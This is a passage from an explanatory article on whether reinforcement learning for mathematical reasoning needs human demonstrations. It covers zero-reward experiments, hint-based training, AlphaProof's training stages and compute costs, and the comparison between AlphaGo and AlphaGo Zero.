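| 0.2 | 97% | 31 |

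At the lowest rate, the model would produce a correct answer in about one training step out of 20. Between successes it would learn nothing about the mathematics, although it might learn other things. For instance, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward weighted the answer and the required format equally, so a group of wrong answers could still teach it formatting.

Many developers discard groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. *Reasoning Curriculum* does this, and other teams also draw more problems to fill the batch. Discarding these groups keeps the updates informative, but it removes the hardest problems from training while the model can't solve them.

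### How imitation changes the odds

Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.02. The whole proof succeeds with probability 0.02^10, or about once in 10^17 attempts. If training on demonstrations raises the probability to 0.7 per step, the proof succeeds with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, and a group of 16 attempts has a 37% chance of containing at least one success. Each step is 35 times as likely to be right, and because these gains multiply over ten steps, the whole proof is almost 3 × 10^15 times as likely to succeed.

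This toy model assumes a single route of exactly ten independent, equally hard steps, no recovery from a wrong step, and equal gains from fine-tuning on every step. Real problems usually have several routes, which raises p. Their steps also vary in difficulty, and one step with a probability of 0.0001 keeps the whole proof rare however easy the other nine become. A final-answer check can also reward a lucky guess, which Lean would reject. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right once in 1,000 times, and a model can earn its first rewards without sound reasoning.

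The calculation is the same wherever the 0.7 comes from. Human demonstrations could supply it, but so could pretraining on enough mathematics, distillation from a stronger model, or RL on easier problems. The calculation therefore shows that RL needs a competent start, but not that the start must come from expert demonstrations.

DeepSeek's trials fit the weaker conclusion. It first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and the largest already solved 15.6% of the AIME 2024 problems before RL. Size can't be the whole explanation, because RL also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. After RL, it reached 22.3% on the AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its standard fine-tuned version.

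### Experiments that start from zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the problem using a task that needs no mathematical knowledge. The model receives a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a centre, and must find the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small fine-tuned model, never solved a star with ten branches of ten points each.

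The success rate stayed at zero with all four RL methods tested: a variant of GRPO, two methods that score intermediate steps, and one that encourages at least one success in a group instead of success in every attempt. But all four worked on a star with three branches of three points, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

Step scoring failed even though it seems designed for this situation. It scores a step by how much the step raises the success rate of attempts that continue from it, so if no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models write the continuations, which produced usable scores for about half of the steps. But the model under training started to repeat characters and words, and it still solved no problems.

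Changing the training problems worked, although changing the algorithm had not. When half of the training problems were stars with five branches of five points, the model also learned the ten-branch task and solved about 85% of it. When it trained only on the five-branch stars, it solved about 65% of the ten-branch task. Some easier problems did not help. When the mixture included two-branch stars, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list without backtracking. Both habits solved the easy half of the training set but failed on the other half.

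So a model that initially fails every attempt at a hard task can learn it without demonstrations if easier problems exercise the same skill. In mathematics, for example, RL on other problems improved Qwen3-4B-Base's performance on the AIME problem. However, the star experiments used one small model on an artificial task, and practice on easier problems may not teach a missing lemma or an unfamiliar construction in the same way.

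*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which models had to learn to produce a particular quotation. The researchers used 10,000 samples to estimate each model's probability of producing it. Models that started with essentially no chance, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, never learned to produce the quotation from a reward for complete success.

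### Learning from rare demonstrations

If demonstrations provide the competent start, reinforcement learning may not need many of them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* using the parity task, in which the model sees a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. Long demonstrations show the running product after every number, while short ones give only the answer. Neural networks learn the task easily from long demonstrations, but to learn it from short ones they are thought to need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the length of the row.

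Let q be the share of long demonstrations in the training data. After next-token training, the models worked through the running products with probability q and got the right answer. The rest of the time they guessed, and half of the guesses were right. But when the models always picked their most probable token, they did no better than chance unless q was above about 1/3.

The threshold follows from the first two tokens. A long answer always begins with the first number in the row, and a short answer matches that number half the time. Once the model has written that number, continuing has weight q and stopping has weight (1 − q)/2. Continuing is more probable only if q > (1 − q)/2, which means q > 1/3.

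RL moves the model across this threshold. In the simplest version, the model writes many answers, and the researchers keep the correct ones and train the model on them. All of the long answers are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so the odds of a long answer, q/(1 − q), double in each round. If long demonstrations make up 1% of the data, the share of long answers among the model's answers passes 1/3 after six rounds, when it reaches about 39%.

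Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this two-stage training learns parity efficiently in a simplified model, a series of linear predictors. The proof assumes that next-token training runs long enough for the model to learn the long demonstrations, that the reward checks the whole chain of working, and that long demonstrations do not become exponentially rarer as the row grows.

Their experiments with transformers, the networks behind current language models, gave similar results. With 50 numbers and q = 0.25, models still did no better than chance after about ten million training sequences, but RL then brought them to full accuracy within a small number of additional sequences. Starting RL too early made the answers longer but did not always make them correct. On multiplication of seven-digit numbers with q = 0.1, models did not master the long examples through next-token training in any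 of three runs, and RL could not succeed afterwards.

In one experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on human-written solutions from GSM8K. They kept the reasoning in only about 5% of the examples and gave just the answer in the others. Fine-tuning alone left the model less accurate than one trained on the full solutions. During RL, it quickly matched the other model's accuracy and then exceeded it, with solutions that no longer resembled the training examples. The researchers suspect that the later gains came from pretraining data.

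The result supports part of the claim about expert data. A few demonstrations can be enough if the model has learned the method they show, because RL will make a rare method the usual one. A jump in accuracy can also be misleading. In the parity task, a model's accuracy could rise from chance to 100% even though it already used the correct method a quarter of the time before RL.

### What coverage theory adds

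Theorists use the term coverage for the probability that a starting model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model with the source of its training text. For an answer y to a problem x, they divide the source's probability by the model's:

π(y | x) / π̂(y | x).

An answer is poorly covered at level N if its probability in the source is at least N times its probability in the model. The measure is the chance that an answer drawn from the source is poorly covered, so lower values are better. For example, a solution with a probability of 10% in the source and 0.01% in the model is 1,000 times as likely in the source. It is poorly covered for someone who can make 100 attempts but not for someone who can make 10,000.

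They prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N, where a model makes N attempts and a judge keeps the best. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, even for long answers on which the usual training loss is large. But in their experiments on a graph task, the model's coverage at times got worse during training while its fit to the source kept improving. The model with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one to start RL from.

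The theorems assume that the model can represent the source distribution. Applying them to a given task also assumes that good answers have a reasonable probability under that distribution. Human data matters for this second assumption, because if the pretraining text contains almost no correct proofs of some kind, there is little reason to expect coverage of such proofs. The theory is less settled for GRPO than for best-of-N, and Chen, Huang and colleagues write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for GRPO.

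Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs that are easy to confuse, the number of attempts that someone has to check and the number that the model has to generate. They take the ideal trained model and find the largest ratio between its probability for an answer and the starting model's. Call this ratio C. Any algorithm in their framework must generate a number of samples of at least the order of

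min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the largest possible reward and β is again the price of drift. The second term matters when β is large, because the ideal model then stays close to the starting model and is easier to reach. The number of checks can be far smaller. An algorithm that deliberately looks for informative attempts needs a number that doesn't depend on C at all, although it may need an impractical amount of computation to choose them.

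In the ten-step example, suppose only one text counts as a correct proof and the ideal model always writes it. Then C is about 10^17 if the model has a 0.02 chance of getting each step right, and about 35 if the chance is 0.7. Better exploration could reduce the proof checker's work in the first case, but the model would still have to generate about 10^17 samples.

Foster and colleagues prove this bound only for models in which training adjusts a linear function of fixed features, and for algorithms that can use the model only by sampling from it. An expert's solution comes from outside the model, so the bound doesn't apply to a developer who has one. They also show that, under further assumptions, exploring step by step makes the work required depend on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In the example, a model with a 0.02 chance per step would need about 50 tries for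 each step and 500 for the whole proof, provided that something, such as an expert's solution, confirmed each correct step before the next one began.

### Revealing part of a solution

The most direct way to use an expert solution inside RL is to give the model the problem and the beginning of the solution, and let it finish. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.4. It then completes the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts, but with the first five steps given, it completes the rest about once in 100. According to the table for groups of 16, giving those steps raises the chance of a useful group from 0.16% to 15%.

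*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this saving, in which a suitable hint reduces the number of attempts needed to nearly the square root of what it was. The model must have a fair probability of writing the hint itself, because it gets no hint when it is tested and has to produce the first half of the solution too. The hint must also make the rest of the solution about as easy to write as the hint itself.

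One example problem gives an equation that a function f on the positive integers must satisfy and asks for the possible values of f(1000). The hint is that applying f twice always returns the original number and that f leaves odd numbers unchanged. The model still has to work out which values f can take at an even number such as 1000.

The researchers selected 26,000 of the hardest problems from a public collection and ran GRPO on Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already good at mathematics. They revealed half of each solution for the first 100 training steps and a quarter for the next 1,900. They ran all tests without hints.

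| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 31.6% | 41.7% |
| Average of five tests | 53.1% | 63.3% |

Reducing the hints helped. A model that saw half of the solution for all 2,000 steps averaged 60.3%. A further stage without hints brought no significant gain. The number of AIME problems that the model failed in all 32 attempts fell from five to two for 2024 and from six to three for 2025.

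These figures compare the model before and after training, so they combine the effect of the hints with that of RL itself. RL on hard problems without hints is a better comparison for isolating their effect. It also improved the model, but much more slowly, which suggests that the hints mainly saved time. Li and colleagues were surprised that the benefit lasted without hints, since they never explicitly trained the model to write the part it had been given. Practice on the second half of a solution may strengthen skills also used in the first half.

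Other researchers have changed what the hint contains and when the model gets it. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) argues against always revealing the opening of the solution. A stronger model divided each solution into pieces and rated their value, and the paper found that usually only one to three pieces per problem were critical. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes a hint only when every attempt in a group has failed. It is given one of the failed attempts and a reference solution, and it receives a higher reward if the hint leads to successes that carry over to the original problem.

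A hint can also describe a method without quoting the solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of finding every base b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56, so b is 21 or 49. A hint might suggest writing both numbers in terms of b and looking at the remainder, leaving the model to do the calculation and find the bases.

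### Rewarding steps that match an expert's

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert's solution to set the reward instead of the prompt. They cut each solution into steps, show the model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, and ask for the next one. The model reasons freely, then commits to a step. GRPO trains the model with a reward based on how similar this step is to the expert's, regardless of the reasoning before it. The model can therefore earn partial credit on a problem it has never solved, without having to copy the expert's way of thinking.

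The similarity is 2M/T, where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the passages they share in the same order. A badly formatted response gets −1. In the last step of the AIME problem, the expert writes "67 + 51 − 1 = 117", which has seven elements if each number and symbol counts as one. A model that leaves out the overlap and writes "67 + 51 = 118" produces five elements, four of which match the expert's, so its reward is 2 × 4/12, or 0.67. A model that correctly writes "118 − 1 = 117" also produces five elements with four matches, and gets the same reward. The reward measures resemblance, as the imitation loss does, so it can fail to distinguish a right step from a wrong one.

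Deng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 difficult questions. The table gives average scores over four sets of competition and university-level problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| RL with an answer check | 24.5% |
| SFT on the expert's final solutions, then RL | 17.4% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 27.6% |
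| Supervised Reinforcement Learning, then RL with an answer check | 28.3% |

SFT made the model considerably worse, and the RL that followed didn't repair the damage. For a small model and a small set of long, difficult demonstrations, the standard order of imitation followed by RL was worse than no training at all. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a competent start as well as provide one. Deng and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, meaning the model learned the particular texts too closely to benefit on new problems.

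The paper's own method produced a modest improvement. When the model always picked its most probable token, its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. The average over 32 attempts per problem, a steadier measure, rose from 10.5% to 13.2%. Dividing solutions into steps accounts for part of the gain, since a similarity reward for the whole solution at once averaged only 25.9% over the four sets.

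In both *QuestA* and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, the expert solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. The results show that an outside solution can help RL on hard problems, but not whether a human solution would do as well. Human solutions often skip steps that the writer finds obvious, and Deng and colleagues note that their method depends on solutions that divide cleanly into steps. The method also needs a model that can already follow instructions and propose coherent steps. If all of the model's proposals are equally unlike the expert's step, they receive equal rewards and the advantages are zero again.

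## AlphaProof and what each stage cost and achieved

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, learned from human-written proofs before it began reinforcement learning. That makes it a better test case for expert data than systems trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. DeepMind had built it by July 2024, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues) described it in full in *Nature* in November 2025. Newer provers have since scored higher, but the paper is still the best public record of what each stage of such a system required.

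### Pretraining without Lean

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. Its encoder reads the current state of a proof, and its decoder writes the next tactic. Pretraining made about 50 passes through roughly 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text. The team removed all Lean code from this data so that pretraining couldn't include formal proofs of the test problems. The data may still have contained ordinary-language solutions to old competition problems.

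The network was first trained on Lean during supervised fine-tuning. The team extracted about 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib's human-written proofs. A state lists the known facts and the remaining goals, and the tactic is the step the human author took next. For example, if the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every natural number n, a sensible tactic splits it into one case where n is even and another where n is odd. Each case becomes a new state with its own next tactic.

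The tactics in these pairs total only about five million tokens, or some 17 per tactic. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, fine-tuning took 500 steps of 4,096 pairs each, or nearly seven passes over the data. The network learned to write valid Lean and to imitate the experts' choice of tactic. It also learned, from the length of the human proofs, to estimate how many steps remained from a given state.

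### How the search finds a proof

For each state, the network produces a policy and a value. The policy assigns probabilities to possible next tactics, and the search draws six tactics from it. The value estimates how much work is left. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a shorter proof has a higher total reward.

When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, only the longest branch counts toward the total. If the parts need three and five more tactics, the total is −6, which is −1 for the split and −5 for the longer branch. Counting every tactic would give −9. The team preferred the longest branch because it encourages the network to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

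The search builds a tree of states that starts from the theorem. In each simulation, it follows the tree down to a state it has not yet expanded, draws six tactics there and runs them in Lean, which rejects the invalid ones. It then uses the value of that state to update the estimates along the path. On the way down, it picks the tactic with the highest

Q + c · π^(1/τ) · √N / (n + 1).

n is the number of earlier visits to this tactic, N is the number of visits to all tactics at the same state, π is the policy's probability for the tactic, and c is a factor that grows with the number of visits. Q is 0.99^(s − 1), where s is the estimated number of steps left. It equals 1 if the tactic is expected to finish the proof, 0.91 if ten steps remain and 0.61 if fifty do. The first term favours tactics that seem to lead to short proofs, and the second favours tactics that the search has tried less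 often. When several goals are open, the search works on the one that looks hardest, since it has to prove them all.

With the published settings, the policy mainly influences which tactics the search considers. Once the search has drawn six tactics at a state, their probabilities hardly affect which one it tries, because with τ = 200, π^(1/τ) is 0.997 for a tactic with a probability of 50% and 0.966 for one with a probability of 0.1%. A state gets another six tactics only after about 2,150 visits, whereas an attempt early in RL has 250 simulations in total. If none of the six tactics at a crucial state is any good, a short search fails, and a proof has to wait for a later attempt with new samples.

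Tree search therefore reduces the need for a competent starting model but doesn't remove it. In the ten-step proof from the previous section, a model with a 0.02 chance of getting each step right succeeds once in 10^17 attempts. If it samples six tactics at each state, the chance that at least one is right rises to 11%. The chance that this happens at all ten states is still about 4 in 10 billion, even if the search explores every branch. For a model with a 0.7 chance of getting each tactic right, the same search has a 99% chance of finding a right tactic at all ten states.

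### Eighty million problems

A prover needs new statements to practise on, unlike a chess program, which can start every game from the same position. People had written far too few statements in Lean, so the team relied on auto-formalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical statements into a formal language.

Experts first translated by hand about 2,500 problems, ranging from basic algebra to Olympiad level, and wrote out the reasoning behind about 50 of the translations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, then wrote similar explanations for the existing translations. This produced about 7,000 training examples, and the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemini on them to translate problems.

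The translator, which supplied AlphaProof's problems, then practised on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one. The translations it proved equivalent were added to the training data along with their reasoning, and the set grew to about 70,000 examples.

The final translator turned about one million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, a panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of its translations correct. The rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics.

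Such errors matter less than they would in a set of demonstrations, where they would teach the model wrong steps. A wrong translation only gives it a different problem, though that problem may be useless or trivial. For example, if a translation of the AIME counting problem leaves out the limits of −100 and 100, the equation has infinitely many solutions, and the claim that there are exactly 117 is false. AlphaProof can still learn from disproving that claim, and half of its training tasks ask for a disproof.

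### Learning from its own proofs

In the main RL phase, a program called the matchmaker chose the statements and directed most of the practice to problems at the edge of the network's ability. It gave full weight to new statements and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. A statement still unsolved after eight attempts got a tenth of that weight, and one proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth. The budget for an attempt started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

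When a search succeeded, AlphaProof added its state–tactic pairs to a store of up to 60 million. The network then learned to predict these tactics with the same kind of loss as in fine-tuning, and used the proof's length to improve its value estimates. A failed attempt changed the matchmaker's records but not the network, whereas GRPO also makes the tokens of failed attempts less probable.

The cycle of searching for proofs, keeping the valid ones and training on them is a form of expert iteration. The "expert" is the network combined with its search, which is stronger than the network alone. A search may need thousands of simulations to find a proof that the network rated as unlikely. After training on that proof, the network proposes similar tactics sooner, which improves the next search. Imitation can take the system beyond Mathlib's proofs because the search keeps finding better proofs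 to imitate.

Mathlib did more than seed AlphaProof, because its proofs also supplied 10% of every batch in main RL, or about 410 million state–tactic pairs over a million steps. The network therefore processed 200 times as many human examples during RL as during fine-tuning, and went through the Mathlib data nearly 1,400 times. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open rebuild of AlphaProof that mixes human proofs into RL in the same way, and gives stability as the reason.

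### Practising for one problem

The team used test-time RL on problems that a long search had failed to solve. In this method, a copy of the trained network keeps learning from variants of a single target problem. If the target is an inequality in four numbers, a variant might fix one of the numbers or weaken the bound.

Gemini wrote most kinds of variant of each target problem, guided by 791 curated pairs of a problem and a variant. It produced simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. Other programs systematically changed the assumptions and goals. Promising variants then served as examples for generating more, for up to 15 rounds, until each target had hundreds of thousands of variants. The network trained on the variants and the target together, Lean checked every proof, and work on a problem stopped once the system had proved it.

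This approach resembles the star experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh, in which practice on smaller stars taught a model to solve larger ones. The network received no solution to the target problem, only related problems that it might be able to solve. This phase still used some human data, since a quarter of each batch came from Mathlib pairs and samples from the main RL model.

### The bill for each stage

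A TPU is Google's chip for AI computing, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.

| Stage | What people supplied | Training steps | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | 3 million | Not in the paper's tally |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib | 500 | About 10 TPU-days |
| Auto-formalization | 1 million problems in ordinary language, 2,500 expert translations, 50 expert explanations | Not stated | About 100,000 TPU-days |
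| Main RL | 3,500 hand-formalized problems, and Mathlib pairs for 10% of each batch | 1 million | About 80,000 TPU-days |
| Test-time RL | 791 curated example pairs, and Mathlib pairs for part of each batch | 2.5 million | 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem |

Main RL used 8,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning, and writing the problems took even more than solving them. The table does not rank the stages by how much they contributed. Fine-tuning needed little computing because pretraining had already prepared the network over three million steps, and because Mathlib's contributors had spent years writing the proofs, labour that is not counted in TPU-days.

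The table also shows how much expert work went into the RL phase, the supposedly self-taught part. Specialists translated problems, explained translations and judged the results. They also added about 100 elementary theorems and several tactics to AlphaProof's version of Lean, many of which are now in Mathlib. The RL phase depended on this work, although none of it was a demonstration for the prover to imitate.

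### Results by computing budget

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had translated into Lean. The miniF2F set consists mostly of high-school competition problems. The formal-imo set contains 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

| Method and average computing per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
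|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Once trained, AlphaProof solves a third of the Olympiad problems in formal-imo with two minutes of one chip's time. Using 360 times as much search raises the solve rate by 10.5 percentage points. Test-time RL with another thousandfold increase in compute, to 500 days of one chip's time, adds 14.6 more and brings the rate to well over half. Any statement of AlphaProof's ability therefore needs to specify how much compute was used.

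Results also varied widely by subject. At the highest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. Its translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so poor practice problems may be part of the reason. Combinatorics might instead be hard for both systems, and the paper has no experiment that separates these explanations.

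### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped main RL and fixed all settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry by hand, but they tried throughout the first day to translate one of the two combinatorics problems without success. AlphaProof worked from the human translations, though these were probably not essential to the result. In a side experiment, the auto-formalization system correctly translated three problems, the same three that AlphaProof solved.

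Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, proposed 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then had to reject the wrong answers and prove the right one. It tried to disprove the candidates in searches of up to ten minutes, which eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

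AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning on each. Only five contestants had solved Problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave every solution full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, of which AlphaProof earned 21.

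The gold-medal threshold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The AI's score matched a silver medallist's, but under conditions that no contestant had. The contestants worked in two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Provers before and after AlphaProof

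Polu and colleagues used expert iteration in Lean before AlphaProof, to train OpenAI's GPT-f prover in 2022. AlphaProof later trained on some of the hand-translated problems from that project. Hubert and colleagues report a score of 36.6% on miniF2F-test for the 2022 system and 96.3% for AlphaProof with two TPU-minutes per problem. AlphaProof trained on far more statements and was tested on a corrected version of miniF2F, so the 60-point difference doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

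Leanstral 1.5, one of the strongest open provers of 2026, also learns by imitation before RL, but from a different mix of data. It has 119 billion parameters and uses six billion at a time. *AIProver* (2026) reports that the model was mid-trained on 6.5 billion Lean tokens before fine-tuning. That is more than a thousand times the five million tokens of tactics that AlphaProof had from Mathlib. Half of the tokens the model learned to produce in fine-tuning came from records of software agents working in Lean, and much of the fine-tuning material shows a program working through a task, with its edits and error messages, instead of a mathematician's finished proof.

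In part of its RL, Leanstral submits a whole proof and revises it using Lean's error messages. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that the model solved 587 of the 672 problems in the full PutnamBench, or 87%, at about $4 per problem. It had eight attempts at each problem, with up to four million tokens per attempt. With 50,000 tokens per attempt, it solved only 44, so here too much of the score depends on the token budget.

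By September 2026, several systems had reported solutions to all 672 problems (*Numina Fuse*, 2026). Some provers skip specialised training. The program described in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) directs general models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and it solved all twelve problems of the 2025 competition in Lean. Building a strong prover therefore no longer requires a separate starting set of Lean proofs, although general models may well have learned from Lean proofs in their own training.

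### What the learning curves measure

AlphaProof's learning curves cover main RL, starting from the fine-tuned network. Solve rates rose on an Olympiad set, a Putnam set and a miniF2F set while the search budget stayed at 4,000 simulations per problem, so more search can't explain the gain. The final network also solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more. The network had learned much of what once required search, and some of what search had not found.

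This is strong evidence that main RL greatly improved the fine-tuned model. The paper plots the intermediate scores but doesn't state them in the text, so it gives no simple figure for how many points RL added. The phase also combined AlphaProof's own proofs, the 80 million statements and continued training on Mathlib. Mathlib probably accounts for little of the gain, because the network had already trained on those proofs almost seven times. But the team didn't report a run that continued with Mathlib alone, which would have settled the question.

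### The missing run without Mathlib

Hubert and colleagues report no ablation of the fine-tuning stage, an experiment that would remove the stage to see what it contributes, in the main text, methods or supplement. Every AlphaProof result comes from a network that had learned from Mathlib's proofs, so the paper can't show that those proofs were necessary.

Without fine-tuning, the network would almost certainly have started badly, because pretraining had excluded Lean. But that would be weak evidence of the value of expert mathematics, because part of what the network learned from Mathlib was how to write Lean. It could also have learned this from Lean code in pretraining or from proofs written by another model.

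An unseeded network could also plausibly get started, because some tactics prove an easy statement in a single word, as `ring` does for the factoring step in the AIME problem. A network that occasionally produced such a word would earn its first rewards on the easiest statements, and the matchmaker would then give it slightly harder ones. The matchmaker has 80 million statements to choose from, so this might work, but progress might also stop at proofs that Lean's automation can handle. The paper's evidence is compatible with both outcomes.

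Leaving out the 500 fine-tuning steps would not isolate the effect of human proofs, because the network would still train on Mathlib's proofs in a tenth of every RL batch and would probably learn from them what it had missed. Isolating that effect would take at least three runs with equal RL computing: the original, one that used Mathlib only for fine-tuning, and one that never trained on Mathlib's proofs. If the last run caught up, the human proofs had saved time, but if it stayed behind however long it trained, they had supplied something that RL could not find alone at that scale. Each full-size run would take about 80,000 TPU-days.

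Even the last run would use human mathematics, because Mathlib is also the toolbox from which AlphaProof builds its proofs. In a 2020 Olympiad problem, four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to show that

a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d · (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)

is always less than 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. It first applies Mathlib's inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then proves the rest with `nlinarith`, a tactic for proving inequalities, and a few hints. AlphaProof chose the inequality and the hints, but people had already proved the inequality and programmed the tactic. A run without demonstrations could still use both the inequality and the tactic.

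Such comparisons take less compute with smaller systems. Kripner and Straka trained their rebuild of AlphaProof on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 human proof steps, and finally by RL on about 97,000 auto-formalized statements. It reached 50.8% on miniF2F-test with 16 attempts per problem, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. They call the supervised phase necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is difficult. Variety was still a problem after fine-tuning. In one run, repeated samples left 32% of the states with fewer tactics to try. Kripner and Straka did not test a version without human proofs either, and they say they lacked the compute for proper ablations.

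DeepMind also tested whether more human Lean code would help, by adding a training stage before fine-tuning on 64 million tokens of Lean from public repositories. At this scale, the raw code brought no improvement beyond the carefully prepared proof steps, so DeepMind dropped the stage. What RL would have achieved without those proof steps remains unknown. DeepMind had run that experiment for Go when it trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games.

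## Training without human demonstrations

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo on human games and AlphaGo Zero on none, so the two programs allow a comparison that the AlphaProof paper lacks. AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, but its success depended on features of Go that mathematics doesn't share.

### AlphaGo and the human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from the online KGS Go Server. On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

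A copy of the imitation-trained network then trained by reinforcement learning (RL), playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The RL network won more than 80% of its games against the network it was copied from. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

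The finished AlphaGo used both networks. Like AlphaProof, it chose its moves by tree search, in which a policy network suggests moves and a value network estimates who is winning. The imitating network gave the search better suggestions, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. But a value network based on the RL network's games worked better for judging positions than one based on the imitating network's games.

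There were also too few human games to train the value network well. When it was trained on the KGS games, it memorised who had won them, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors became almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero with random parameters, so it began by playing random moves (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). It ran a search of 1,600 simulations for each move, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The search usually found better moves than the network could alone, so the network had stronger play to imitate. AlphaProof later learned from its own searches in much the same way.

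After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100 games to 0. The score doesn't measure the effect of training without human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. In a separate test, using a newer type of network and merging the policy and value networks each added about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

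To compare the training data directly, the team trained an identical network on the KGS games. This network predicted 60.4% of human moves and at first played better than the self-taught network. Within 24 hours, the self-taught network was beating it, despite being worse at predicting human moves. This is a fair comparison of imitation with RL, but it doesn't show whether human games would help a program that was later trained with RL.

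AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board and on quick simulated games, so the human games may not explain its defeat. Master had itself beaten top professionals 60–0, so a Go program could become superhuman whether or not it started from human games.

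AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and came to prefer some variations that were new to professionals. But it learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that people learn early, only late in its training.

### Why Go's method doesn't carry over

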